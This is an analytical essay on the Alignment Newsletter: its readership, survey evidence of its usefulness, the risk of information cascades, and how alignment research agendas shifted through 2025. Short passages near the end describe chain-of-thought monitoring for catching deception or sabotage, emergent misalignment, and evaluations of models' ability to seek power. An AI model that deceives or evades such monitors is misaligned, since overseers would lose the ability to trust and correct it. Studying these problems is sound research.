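|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 139 | The launch announcement |
| 3 and 4 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| 14 and 15 | 77 | He no longer knew |
| 16 and 17 | 112 | A tweet by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about his favourite newsletters |
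| 17 and 18 | 29 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's decision to feature issue 13 |
| 18 and 19 | 37 | After-effects of the previous two weeks |
| 30 and 31 | 36 | Rosie Campbell's blog post about newsletters |

These weeks added 520 subscribers, 59% of the year's growth, while the other weeks added about eight each. Over the next two years the list grew by about 15 a week without any publicity from Shah, so word of mouth had become more effective.

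The newsletter already had 412 subscribers when Brundage's tweet brought in 112 more, and Shah thought the entire field had 100 to 200 researchers. Many of the new subscribers must have come from outside the field. Shah wasn't sure how much such readers would gain, because he wrote for people who already knew the basic arguments about AI safety.

### Shah's sample of 25 subscribers

To find out who was on the list, Shah picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. He sorted the 25 roughly as follows:

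- six researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster
- five people he couldn't easily find
- four members of the community concerned with existential risk
- three students
- three people interested in AI and existential risk
- two AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk
- two people involved with AI startups

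Community members and sympathetic AI researchers make up 24% of the sample, which would be about 210 of the 889 subscribers. But the sample has only 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval is about 100 to 390, and some of the community members may not have been researchers. The sample is compatible with Shah's belief that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, but also with many researchers never having subscribed. A better test would be to check how many people on a list of alignment researchers were subscribers.

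The six researchers with no obvious interest in existential risk also represent about 210 subscribers. They are the best sign that the newsletter reached beyond people already worried about AI. Shah couldn't work out why they had subscribed, and the same was true of almost every subscriber he didn't already know.

### What readers told Shah

Shah asked readers of the retrospective on LessWrong what the newsletter was worth to them. Five people replied in the thread he set up for the question, and three described themselves as lay people or as not seriously involved in AI research. One helped with infrastructure for technical people and read the newsletter now and then to follow general trends. Another browsed it on LessWrong and planned to go back through the archive if they took up the subject in a few years. The third understood some items through analogies with more familiar subjects and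 liked seeing where Shah disagreed with a paper.

The fourth reply came from the college student who enjoyed the regular reassurance. One of Shah's guesses was that some people subscribed to feel part of an elite that understood the jargon, and the student admitted this might be true in their case. But the student also looked up anything in the summaries they didn't understand, which is some evidence against Shah's worry about an illusion of understanding. Only the fifth reply described the use Shah cared about most. Its writer found the newsletter "extremely helpful" for keeping up with alignment research and thought reading it had been an excellent use of time.

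These replies mostly show that the newsletter was useful to skimmers, whose benefit Shah had counted as zero. He answered that skimmers probably far outnumbered thorough readers, so hearing from a few skimmers didn't mean there were no thorough readers. He gave more weight to thanks from people in the field, which convinced him that the newsletter was valuable to them even though he couldn't say how. But people who found it useless had little reason to tell him.

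Shah also ran reader surveys in 2019 and 2021, but he doesn't appear to have published the results of either. The 2019 survey was for people who had read at least one issue in the previous two months, so it left out people who had stopped reading. He preferred people to read the retrospective before answering, which meant they would see his list of benefits first. In 2021 he wrote that he was as uncertain about the newsletter's impact as he had been two years earlier, so the 2019 survey evidently didn't settle the question.

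### The 2022 survey of alignment resources

The best public evidence on usefulness comes from a survey reported in *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (Filan, 2022). Daniel Filan, who had offered to supervise CHAI interns in 2017, says he originally wanted to know how useful people found his own podcast, the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP). He widened the survey to 24 resources that mostly summarise, discuss or propose research, including books, courses, podcasts, talks and conversations with researchers. The survey didn't cover CHAI's annotated bibliography.

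Participants ticked each resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on, then rated its usefulness from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). They also estimated how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field and to a paid alignment researcher, using a scale on which each point covered 20 percentage points, so 3 meant a probability of 60–80%.

Filan received 139 entries with information about the participant, but only 99 with usable ratings. Of the 139 participants, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career, 51 spent some of their time solving technical alignment problems, and 30 were paid for technical alignment research. These groups overlap, and their sizes are approximate because people didn't always tick every statement that applied to them. For example, 109 said they were interested in alignment research, but only 95 said they had heard of AI alignment.

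Filan ranked the resources by average rating and by total usefulness, which is the average multiplied by the number of people who gave a rating. Dividing the total by the average therefore recovers the number of raters:

raters = total usefulness ÷ average rating.

Filan published only the highest-ranked resources in each list. The newsletter isn't on his list of averages for all respondents, so its average rounded to 2.5 or less. The unrounded average was therefore below 2.55, and 117 ÷ 2.55 is 45.9, so at least 46 people rated the newsletter.

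| Resource, all respondents | Total usefulness | Average | Raters (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 167 | 2.6 | About 64 |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 166 | 2.6 | About 64 |
| Talks by alignment researchers | 134 | 2.5 or less | At least 53 |
| Robert Miles's videos | 131 | 2.7 | 48 or 49 |
| Alignment Newsletter | 117 | 2.5 or less | At least 46 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 107 | 3.1 | 34 or 35 |
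| AXRP | 59 | 2.6 | About 23 |

The newsletter came fifth because many people had used it; their average rating was not unusually high. Conversations had a much higher average rating, but fewer people had had them. At least twice as many people rated the newsletter as rated AXRP.

Total usefulness also doesn't account for the time a resource takes. Shah commented under the results that the newsletter probably took less time than some of the resources ranked above it, which would make it useful for the time spent. That depends on how people read it, since ten minutes on each of 173 issues adds up to about 29 hours, more than many people would spend on *Superintelligence*.

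### Who found the newsletter useful

The same calculation gives the number of raters in each group.

| Group | Newsletter's total usefulness | Average | Raters (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to enter the field | 76 (second) | 2.7 or less | At least 28 |
| Spending time on alignment problems | 42 (fourth) | 2.6 | 16 |
| Paid for technical alignment research | 19 or less | 3.2 (second) | At most 6 |

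People trying to enter the field accounted for 76 of the newsletter's 117 points, or 65%. That was the largest share among the five highest-ranked resources, ahead of the 80,000 Hours podcast (57%), talks (54%), Miles's videos (51%) and *Superintelligence* (39%). Shah had written mainly for people already in the field. When he started, he hadn't expected helping newcomers to be a large benefit, but the survey suggests it may have been the largest.

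Paid researchers gave the newsletter an average rating of 3.2, but only four to six of them can have rated it. The newsletter's total was 19 or less, which allows at most six ratings at that average, and three or fewer whole-number ratings can't average 3.2. The average looks like the newsletter's best result. Only AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants work on research projects, did better with this group, at 3.7.

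One rater could have changed the ranking. If there were five raters and one had given a 2 instead of a 4, the average would have fallen to 2.8, level with AXRP and Miles's videos. Filan reported a standard error of 0.4, a measure of how much the average would vary between samples. For such a small group, that gives a 95% range of roughly 2.1 to 4. The rating is good evidence that a few professionals found the newsletter useful, but it can't show that professionals valued it more than other readers did.

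### How many researchers had used it

Shah was more interested in how few researchers had rated the newsletter. He calculated that at most 6 of the 30 paid researchers (20%) and 16 of the 51 people working on alignment problems (31%) had used it. These shares seemed low to him, and he called them a signal against his main theory of how the newsletter had an impact.

Shah's percentages are probably too low. The counts of 30 paid researchers and 51 people working on alignment problems must come from all 139 entries, because the same list includes 109 people interested in alignment research, and only 99 people gave usable ratings. If the same proportion of each group gave usable ratings, about 21 paid researchers and 36 people working on alignment problems did so. The newsletter's share would then be up to 29% of the first group and 44% of the second.

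Even 21 may be too many. Only nine paid researchers rated conversations with other alignment researchers at conferences, and it would be surprising if more than half of paid researchers had never spent 30 minutes in them. Either fewer than 21 gave usable ratings or some did not tick every resource they had used.

Comparing resources within a group doesn't require knowing the group's true size. Among paid researchers, at most six rated the newsletter, compared with eight for AXRP, nine for conversations and at least ten for talks. Among people working on alignment problems, 16 rated the newsletter, 14 rated conversations and at least 18 rated talks. The newsletter was therefore one of the more widely used resources in the second group but apparently not in the first, though the difference between six and eight people is too small to mean much.

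The survey also came late in the newsletter's life. Shah had sent no issues for more than five months before July 2022, so people who became researchers during that time had less chance to discover it. In 2019, when the field was smaller, he said that nearly everyone in it read the newsletter. That could have been closer to the truth then, but the survey does not support it for 2022.

### Recommendations, and CHAI's other resources

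Paid researchers gave the newsletter 3.0 when asked whether they would recommend it to their peers. It tied for third with the ML Safety Newsletter, behind conversations (3.7) and AXRP (3.3). Its score for newcomers was 2.8 or less. The gap could be as small as 0.2, and the same few people gave both scores, but the higher score for peers fits Shah's view that he was writing for insiders.

Paid researchers preferred the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (3.7) and Miles's videos (3.4) for newcomers. People trying to enter the field gave these resources the same scores as the paid researchers did. They gave the newsletter 2.6 or less, even though it ranked second among them in total usefulness. They may have found it useful for keeping up with the field but thought a friend should start somewhere else.

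Two other resources on Filan's list came from people at CHAI. Russell's book *Human Compatible* ranked fifth, with a score of 2.8, among resources that people trying to enter the field would recommend to other newcomers. It isn't in any of the published lists for usefulness. Shah's *Value Learning* sequence isn't in any published list, whereas MIRI's *Embedded Agency* sequence made the lists of total usefulness for both people working on alignment problems and paid researchers.

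Among all respondents, the book and Shah's sequence each had a total of 85 or less and an average of 2.5 or less. Filan left out the lower rankings because he didn't want to "name and shame" anyone, so either resource could have been just below the cutoff or near the bottom, and its omission doesn't mean that readers disliked it. His data and the script that produces the full rankings are on GitHub.

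### How participants were recruited

Some of the people who rated the newsletter in Filan's survey probably found the survey through the newsletter. Alignment Newsletter issue 172, which appeared while his survey was running, opened by asking readers to complete an anonymous survey on alignment resources. It said that an outside collaborator was running the survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). An anonymous LessWrong post, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), described the survey in much the same way on 30 June. Filan had help from CEA and had asked many people to promote his survey, so that participants wouldn't guess it was his and adjust their ratings of AXRP. The newsletter was almost certainly advertising Filan's survey, since the date, subject and organisers all match.

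The advertisement could have had a large effect. If issue 172 had about 950 openers, as issues did in 2021, all 46 raters could have come from fewer than 5% of them. Suppose 20 of the 46 took part only because of the newsletter. Without them, the newsletter would have reached 26 of 79 participants, or 33%, instead of 46 of 99, or 46%. Its rank might have fallen less, because other resources would have lost raters too.

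At most six of the newsletter's raters were paid researchers. This low number is more striking because the newsletter was more likely than most resources to bring its own readers into the survey.

Other recruitment channels had their own biases. *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are especially likely to know the two resources with the highest totals, the 80,000 Hours podcast and *Superintelligence*. Participants on LessWrong were asked to share the survey with people in their network, which would tend to bring in others with similar reading habits. Participants could say where they had heard about the survey, so a useful check would be to recalculate the rankings without those who named the newsletter. Filan's article doesn't include this calculation.

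### The recording error and Filan's later doubts

Filan lost 40 of the 139 entries, mainly because of a mistake in how he set up the survey. If a participant pressed the back button and changed a rating, the program scrambled that person's results beyond recovery. Someone who rated 15 resources had more chances to go back than someone who rated three, so the error probably removed a larger share of the people who had used many resources. Those people were also more likely to have used the newsletter, so if more of them were lost, the survey understates its reach.

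The 30-minute threshold probably raised the average ratings. Someone who skimmed one issue, found it too technical and unsubscribed would not have rated the newsletter. Filan made a similar point when he reviewed the survey about a year later. If a few people use a resource and all find it very useful, he wrote, it is hard to tell whether those who chose not to use it would agree.

He had also come to doubt the wording, because "useful" can describe a resource that taught someone a new idea, saved them time or kept them motivated. In conversation, he now preferred to ask people whether they had learned something from a resource, as well as whether they liked it. For the newsletter, asking about learning would have come closer to measuring the benefit Shah cared about most.

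Filan also acknowledged that it wasn't ideal for him to run a survey in which his own podcast, AXRP, could do well. But he published results that disappointed him, including AXRP's low score for newcomers.

Filan wasn't sure that the survey had influenced anyone much. One person hoping to enter the field called it a useful collection of recommendations. But when Filan included some of the data in a grant application for AXRP, the reviewer, Asya Bergal, didn't look at them closely. She explained in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, that she was already inclined to fund the podcast. The podcast received $23,544 for 12 more episodes. Filan's results came out in November 2022, more than three months after the newsletter's last issue, so Shah couldn't have used them to improve it.

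## Testing whether readers' views followed the newsletter

Filan's survey asked only about the newsletter's usefulness, so it didn't measure whether readers had adopted Shah's views, which they could have done without noticing. Shah had discussed this kind of influence in 2019, in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, as the only possible harm he thought important enough to include. He believed that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter, so researchers might all come to accept a claim just because it had appeared there, and then each become too confident in it because everyone else accepted it too.

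Shah called this an information cascade. The term comes from economics, where it means something slightly different, and the two problems need different remedies.

### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which it makes sense for people to copy those before them, whatever their own information suggests. One of its examples is a paper sent to several journals. No referee can judge quality perfectly, so a referee who learns that another journal rejected the paper has some reason to reject it too, and even more reason after two rejections.

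In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right with probability p, which is more than half. They can see what earlier people decided but not what clues those people had. Applied to researchers who are considering a new research agenda, the model works like this:

1. The first researcher follows her own clue.
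2. The second can infer the first one's clue from her decision. If his own clue agrees, he does the same. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. If both took up the agenda, the third will take it up too, even if her clue is against it.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have joined in any case, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

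The chance that the researchers eventually settle on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

If each clue is right 70% of the time, everyone ends up making the right choice about 75% of the time and the wrong choice the other 25%, however many researchers there are. The majority view of 11 researchers who judged independently would be right about 92% of the time. With clues this good, there is a 96% chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have decided.

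The group in the model goes wrong even though nobody in it is gullible, because people's decisions stop revealing what they know. If later researchers could see the earlier clues directly, enough contrary ones would change their minds. Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that a small amount of new public evidence can reverse a cascade, because cascades rest on very little information.

A newsletter could therefore prevent a cascade as well as start one. Researchers who see only which agendas their colleagues take up are in the same position as the people in the model. Those who read a summary of the evidence and the reasons for and against an agenda see something closer to the clues themselves. Shah's longer explanations gave readers more of this than his early "advertisements" did. But he kept his strongest criticisms for the CHAI version, so public readers missed some of the clues that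 pointed the other way.

### Counting one source many times

The mistake Shah described is simpler than a cascade. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then reads it in a source that is right 70% of the time. The odds that the claim is true are now 7 to 3. If ten researchers all take the claim from that source, the odds are still 7 to 3. But someone who mistakes them for ten independent judges will multiply the odds together ten times:

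(7/3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1.

The evidence supports 70% confidence, and this person has more than 99.9%.

If k of the judgements are independent, the correct odds are (7/3)^k. For example, if two of the ten researchers checked the claim themselves, were as reliable as the source, and agreed with it, there are three independent judgements and the odds are about 13 to 1. Anyone relying on colleagues' agreement therefore needs to know how many of them checked the claim.

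Unanimity on a hard question should make people suspect a common source, because ten independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would all agree only about 3% of the time. But the question may also have been easier than people thought.

A catalogue entry for a paper on cascades shows how readers can come to share an error. In the abstract by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people follow others "without regard to" their own information, but the online catalogue EconPapers has "with regard to". Ten students who learned the definition from that entry would agree with one another but have it backwards.

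### Shah's reasons for not worrying much

Shah thought the risk was small. He doubted that any single idea could spread through the newsletter, because it covered so much that some readers would forget any given item. He thought only "big" ideas that he repeated often could pose a risk. The most obvious was his opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky picture of AI risk, yet that picture was still common. He would also have been very surprised if established researchers had accepted a big idea solely because others did, though he thought they might give other people's opinions too much weight.

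But in the same retrospective, he wrote that the newsletter probably shaped the views of a significant fraction of the people thinking about AI safety, which was partly why he kept strong criticism out of it.

Forgetting is a weaker protection against Shah's influence than it seems, because people who forget his opinion on a narrow topic may have no opinion of their own. Suppose 150 researchers read a summary of an obscure paper, 15 remember what Shah thought of it, and two have read the paper. A newcomer who asks around will hear Shah's view from up to 15 people and little or no dissent from the rest. Small ideas may therefore have been at greater risk than big ones. Memory also mattered less because anyone could look up Shah's opinion of a paper in the database long after the issue came out.

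The Bostrom/Yudkowsky picture could have stayed common even if many readers changed their minds. If support had fallen from 80% of researchers to 50%, Shah would still have found it common, and nobody had measured it. The picture was also hard for the newsletter to displace because it had a well-known book and many essays behind it. A new idea with no established rival would have met less resistance.

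Shah's confidence in established researchers is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it. It also leaves out newcomers, who accounted for most of the newsletter's total usefulness in the 2022 survey and often had no settled view. A researcher can also make the counting mistake without taking anything solely on trust. Someone who reads a paper carefully and forms an opinion can still become much too confident by also counting the borrowed opinions of nine colleagues.

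### Whether labelled opinions protect readers

Shah asked readers of the retrospective whether he was underestimating the danger. One replied that the risk was very low, mainly because it was clear that the newsletter was a newsletter and that Shah's opinions were distinct from those of the papers' authors. This reader also thought people in the field were unusually alert to cascades.

Shah answered that journalism is just as easy to recognise, yet people accept what journalists write uncritically. Those people are mostly not experts, but a researcher reading about someone else's specialty isn't much of an expert either. He agreed that keeping the opinions separate was very helpful and called it the main reason he wasn't too worried, but he didn't feel confident that it was enough.

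Someone who reads the label "Rohin's opinion" above a paragraph knows whose judgement it is, but a colleague who hears the same judgement over lunch a month later probably doesn't, and may count it as a separate one. Labels also can't help with selection, because Shah's decisions to leave papers out weren't labelled.

The reader suggested that two contributors write different opinions on the same paper, which would "kill the cascade dead" for that paper. This would work in the economists' model, since readers would see two clues instead of one. It would work less well if the second writer had read Shah's opinion first.

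The reader also said that if nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted, either the field was failing to settle its questions or the newsletter was leaving out the ideas it might settle on. Shah replied that he would want his correct opinions to spread and was worried about the wrong ones. Widespread agreement with the newsletter is therefore poor evidence of a cascade. The informative cases are those where Shah was wrong or changed his mind.

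### How to trace an idea

The first step in tracing an idea is to find out when it became common. If that was before Shah wrote about it, the newsletter may have reinforced the idea but couldn't have introduced it.

The next step is to find people other than Shah who cite or credit the newsletter. LessWrong lists seven posts that link to his retrospective. Five are Shah's own, and the other two are copies, on two websites, of a single announcement of a newsletter called ML Safety Updates. Excluding Shah's posts and the duplicate leaves one outside source, and its subject suggests an interest in how to run a newsletter more than in Shah's ideas about alignment.

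It is equally important to check whether readers got their views elsewhere, such as from the original paper, a book, a course or a colleague. Someone who read both the paper and Shah's summary may not know which one persuaded them.

Shared mistakes can help tell these routes apart, because people who reach the truth independently will agree but are less likely to make the same odd error. For example, the podcast notes for issue 173 had "overtrained" instead of "undertrained" in their account of the Chinchilla result. Someone who repeated that error probably got it from the notes, but the correct word could have come from the paper, the newsletter or dozens of other accounts.

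Dated changes in Shah's own views can also help. He recalled on LessWrong that he at first doubted deep learning would lead to AGI because he thought it generalised too poorly. In June 2018 he was extremely surprised by OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a complex video game with very simple methods, and he spent months trying to understand its success. By about mid-2019 he had reached roughly the views he still holds. The newsletter was running throughout, so readers who followed his lead should have changed their views in the same direction a little later. But readers could also see OpenAI Five for themselves. To separate the two influences, one would have to show that subscribers changed their minds more than similar researchers who didn't subscribe.

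### Assistance games as a test case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published their paper on the assistance game nearly two years before the newsletter's first public issue, and CHAI's bibliography recommended the paper. The newsletter can only have helped to spread the idea or the objections to it.

Yudkowsky's objection that the robot's uncertainty runs out is easy to trace. Issue 69 covered it in 2019, and the blogger Scott Alexander later wrote about the same argument in an essay released as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022). He imagined people celebrating an AI that pursues their preferences, until it announces that it will cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour.

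Alexander's essay cites as its source a MIRI article that replied directly to CHAI, and he said he had struggled with the article for a really long time. He had almost certainly heard of the newsletter, because a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, had brought it new subscribers in 2018. An investigator who checked only whether Alexander knew of the newsletter and later discussed an argument that had appeared in it might credit Shah instead of MIRI. Alexander may also have read issue 69, but his account can be explained without it.

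A second objection is harder to trace. Thomas and Eli (2022) argued in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that assistance games don't fit deep learning. Thomas, who wrote most of the overview, was about 95% confident that deep learning would scale to AGI. If so, the hard part is getting a trained system to try to maximise the human's reward, and the assistance game doesn't explain how to do that. Shah had made a closely related point in issue 69, warning that training could produce a system with its own objectives.

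The resemblance makes the newsletter a possible source, but there are several others. Thomas worked on the overview while at MATS, where John Wentworth mentored him, and he credited conversations with other participants. The overview lists six earlier surveys of the field, but not the newsletter or Shah's 2018–19 review. Two of the six are by Neel Nanda and Andrew Critch, who had both worked at CHAI, so CHAI may have influenced the overview through them. Thomas could also have worked out the objection himself, since it follows fairly directly from expecting deep learning to produce AGI.

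A LessWrong commenter chose a 2019 blog post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov as representative of writing on alignment from before 2020. The post is about a household robot that might break things while cleaning, because its designers specified a clean room and forgot to mention everything they wanted left alone. The commenter argued that if someone builds a robot that cleans well, breaks nothing and lets its owner switch it off, researchers should admit they have solved a substantial part of what they used to call the alignment problem.

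The comment is evidence that the post was typical, but it doesn't show whether its authors influenced the field or were influenced by it. Shah replied that he had never thought of himself as largely agreeing with LessWrong, and that by about mid-2019 he was probably less worried that a slightly wrong objective would be disastrous. He also warned against relying too heavily on posts written for machine learning researchers, since they didn't necessarily give the full reasons for the work. Someone who traced his influence through his research could therefore credit him with spreading a worry he was giving up. His signed opinions in the newsletter are a better guide to what readers could have learned from him.

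The same commenter recalled that arguments for optimism had spread much less widely on LessWrong than arguments for pessimism, although Shah had devoted a whole issue of the newsletter to optimism. If the commenter remembered correctly, this supports Shah's impression that the newsletter hadn't displaced the older picture.

### How the lists of problems changed

If the reading list and the newsletter set the field's agenda, later lists of research should include problems like the ones they emphasised. CHAI named seven open problems in 2016. Thomas and Eli's overview covers 24 groups and projects. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, covers about 70 research agendas active in the year to November 2025. The table matches CHAI's problems with the closest later work. The numbers in brackets are Arb Research's estimates of full-time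 staff.

| CHAI's problem, 2016 | Closest work in 2022 | Closest work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Part of MIRI's programme | Two small agendas (1–10 each) |
| Foundational work | MIRI's mathematics of goals and agency | Several small agendas, such as how an AI that modifies itself could keep its goals (1–10) |
| Interactive AI | No group with this as its stated focus | No agenda of that name |
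| Preference inference | Assistance games at CHAI | Assistance games (no estimate) |
| Reward engineering | Learning from human feedback at OpenAI; reward specification in Hadfield-Menell's group | Safer reinforcement learning (20–70) |
| Robustness | Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's academic groups, among others | Several agendas, including filters and monitors for deployed models (100 or more) |
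| Transparency | Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood | Many agendas, including reverse engineering of neural networks (100–200) |

Six of the seven problems persisted in some form. Interactive AI disappeared as a separate heading, although several agendas still include keeping people involved in an AI system's decisions. Transparency, usually called interpretability in 2025, grew the most and had a whole division of the review that year.

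CHAI's founding problem also lasted better than its preferred solution, assistance games. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the reviewers' guesses about which classic alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. It lists 24 agendas for the problem that human values are hard to specify, and six for the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. Most of the 24 have little to do with assistance games. These include making training data with AI, and changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs.

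The review has one entry for assistance games, with five publications, compared with 44 for an agenda that breaks down a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. CHAI's line of work continues, though. One of the five publications describes a method for solving assistance games on a larger scale, and under corrigibility the review lists an extension of the off-switch game by the former CHAI intern Andrew Garber and others. The subject of these papers and Garber's internship connect them to CHAI's research, so they can be explained without the newsletter.

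### Problems that came from language models

Much of the 2025 review concerns problems that CHAI couldn't have listed in 2016, because they depend on language models:

- **Chain-of-thought monitoring** means checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, in the hope of catching deception or sabotage. It works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.
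- **Emergent misalignment** is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. It began as an experimental result and quickly became an agenda with an estimated 10 to 50 staff.
- **Model specifications** are written descriptions of the values and rules a model should follow. Developers use them both to train a model and to judge whether it behaves as intended.

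Work on monitoring grew quickly. In 2022 Thomas and Eli listed a similar idea, which was to get an AI to reason in ordinary language and then oversee that reasoning. They described it as roughly one person's summer project, though they noted that others were working on it. By 2025 Arb Research estimated that 10 to 100 people were working on chain-of-thought monitoring, with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly all of this growth came after the newsletter's last issue.

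Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, were also missing from CHAI's headings. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) counts 34 papers on testing models' capabilities and another 13 on their ability to carry out long tasks on their own. Evaluations are also prominent in official priorities. The first main chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers risk assessment and starts with evaluations. CHAI does have a connection to this work through Beth Barnes, one of its early interns, who in 2022 was at the Alignment Research Center building tests of whether language models were capable enough to seek power successfully. Her project depended on language models, so nobody could have got the idea in that form from a 2016 reading list.

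The three lists differ too much for precise comparisons. CHAI listed problems, Thomas and Eli mostly listed organisations, and Arb Research listed agendas, which it split more finely in some areas than in others. Thomas and Eli weren't familiar with most academic alignment research, so they probably missed a good deal of work on robustness. The 2025 reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects. Their *Methodology* says the review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025 both because the field had grown and because they had searched harder. They also changed the categories to suit that year's research, so a new heading doesn't always mean a new problem.

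Even so, the changes in the field don't seem to follow Shah's account of it. His 2018–19 review barely covered interpretability, which has since become one of the largest areas. Most of the new agendas are due to language models, which affected everyone, including researchers who didn't read the newsletter. But a list of topics can't show what researchers believe about them. For example, a researcher could have learned from Shah to expect smaller failures before a catastrophe and then worked on interpretability.

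Judging by the names in the 2025 review, an early introduction to the field did little to fix people's later topics. The review lists at least four of CHAI's 13 interns from 2021 whose later work was missing from CHAI's directory: Neel Nanda, in interpretability at Google DeepMind; Carlo Attubato, in detecting lies by AI systems; Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, in safer reinforcement learning; and Joe Benton, presumably the directory's Joseph Benton, at Anthropic. None of the four is listed under assistance games. Including them raises the number of that year's interns known to have gone into alignment or a closely related field from four to eight.

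## Estimating what would have happened without it

The newsletter's counterfactual influence is the difference between what its readers learned and did and what they would have learned and done if it had never existed. This influence may be much smaller than the ratings in Filan's survey suggest, since readers could find the newsletter useful for telling them about papers and other news they would soon have come across elsewhere.

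### What else researchers could read

| Source | What readers got | Main difference from the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | Researchers' own posts in full, with discussion | Few mainstream academic papers, and no regular summaries |
| *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | A yearly assessment of each organisation's research and finances | Meant for donors, and up to a year behind |
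| *Import AI* | News and opinion about AI in general | Alignment was a small part of it |
| MIRI's newsletter | MIRI's research and news | Mostly about one organisation |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Dan Hendrycks's summaries of safety research in machine learning | Narrower, and a latecomer |

The Alignment Forum could have replaced some parts of the newsletter much better than others. *Alignment as Translation* by John Wentworth, the highlight of issue 94, was itself a forum post, so researchers who followed the forum had probably seen it before Shah summarised it. The highlight of issue 148 was a machine learning paper about how classifiers behave on new data, which nobody had much reason to post there. The newsletter therefore probably did more to make alignment researchers aware of academic papers than of forum posts.

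A writer who uses the name Larks published the yearly review from 2016 to 2021. Thomas and Eli list it among the earlier overviews of the field. It was better than the newsletter in some respects. Shah wrote that the 2020 edition was a stark demonstration of how much work he didn't cover. Larks also criticised research more openly. In the 2021 edition, for example, Larks called the models in a post by CHAI's Andrew Critch a bit confusing and used standard economics to argue against them. But that edition covered research from December 2020 onwards, so anyone relying on it might have waited a year to hear about a paper.

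Without the newsletter, readers could have replaced Shah's links more easily than his summaries. He thought researchers would have kept up with the field less well without the summaries. For academic papers, he often tried to write something more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion together. None of the other sources offered such summaries every week across all of technical alignment.

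Someone else might have started a newsletter if Shah hadn't. The original suggestion at CHAI was for members to take turns writing it, so CHAI's researchers would probably have had some kind of weekly list without him. It is much less clear that anyone would have kept it going for four years or opened it to the public.

### What one reader expected to lose

One reader of the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* said they wouldn't know how else to find all the new work, but only if "the newsletter went away and nothing else changes".

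The comment is good evidence that the reader relied on the newsletter in 2019. It is weaker evidence of what they would have missed without it, because they might have followed more blogs, asked colleagues or subscribed to something else. In the same comment, they suggested that Shah create a separate forum post for each important paper that wasn't already on the Alignment Forum, which would have been a partial substitute. They were also talking about finding *all* the relevant work, so someone who found 80% of it by other means could truthfully have made the same comment.

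### How much time the newsletter had to save

The newsletter cost Shah 300 to 400 extra hours in its first year, and 8 to 10 an issue by April 2019. If an issue costs h hours and N researchers read it, the newsletter breaks even in time when each of them saves

60h / N

minutes per issue. With 8 hours and 200 readers, that is 2.4 minutes. With 10 hours and 100 readers, it is 6 minutes.

This assumes that all 100 to 200 researchers in Shah's estimate read every issue. In 2019, about half of subscribers opened a typical issue. If researchers opened issues at the same rate, each reader had to save twice as much time. The table also shows the result of counting all 15 to 20 hours that Shah, Ngo and Hendrycks spent on an issue.

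| Cost per issue | Minutes each reader must save if all researchers read it | If half read it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8–7.7 hours (average extra time in the first year) | 1.7–4.6 | 3.5–9.2 |
| 8–10 hours (extra time by April 2019) | 2.4–6 | 4.8–12 |
| 15–20 hours (all time) | 4.5–12 | 9–24 |

The extra hours are better for judging Shah's own decision, because he would have read many of the papers anyway. They leave out the two to five hours from Ngo and Hendrycks. Adding those would raise the middle row to between 3 and 9 minutes if everyone read the issue. A funder hiring someone to write a similar newsletter should use the full 15 to 20 hours, unless that person already reads as much as Shah did.

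The time spent reading the newsletter also has to be subtracted from the saving. If an issue takes ten minutes to read, it must save each reader about 12 to 16 minutes of other work to leave a gain of 2.4 to 6 minutes. A reader would save that much by skipping, once every four or five issues, a paper that would have wasted an hour. That seems plausible for someone who reads widely, but less so for a specialist who can already tell which papers to skip.

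Substitutes raise the requirement further. Let s be the share of the benefit that readers would have got from the forum and other sources. Compared with having no source at all, the newsletter then has to save each reader

60h / [N(1 − s)]

minutes per issue. If other sources would have provided three quarters of the benefit, the range for 8 to 10 hours rises from 2.4–6 minutes to about 10–24. Filan's survey didn't ask what people would have read instead, so it can't supply a value for s.

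### Benefits and costs beyond time

Shah cared more about telling researchers about work outside their subfields than about saving them time, and someone who discovers a new subfield will probably spend more time reading. A few such discoveries could outweigh all the time saved. If one researcher a year avoided spending ten weeks on a problem that somebody else had already solved, that alone would offset 400 hours.

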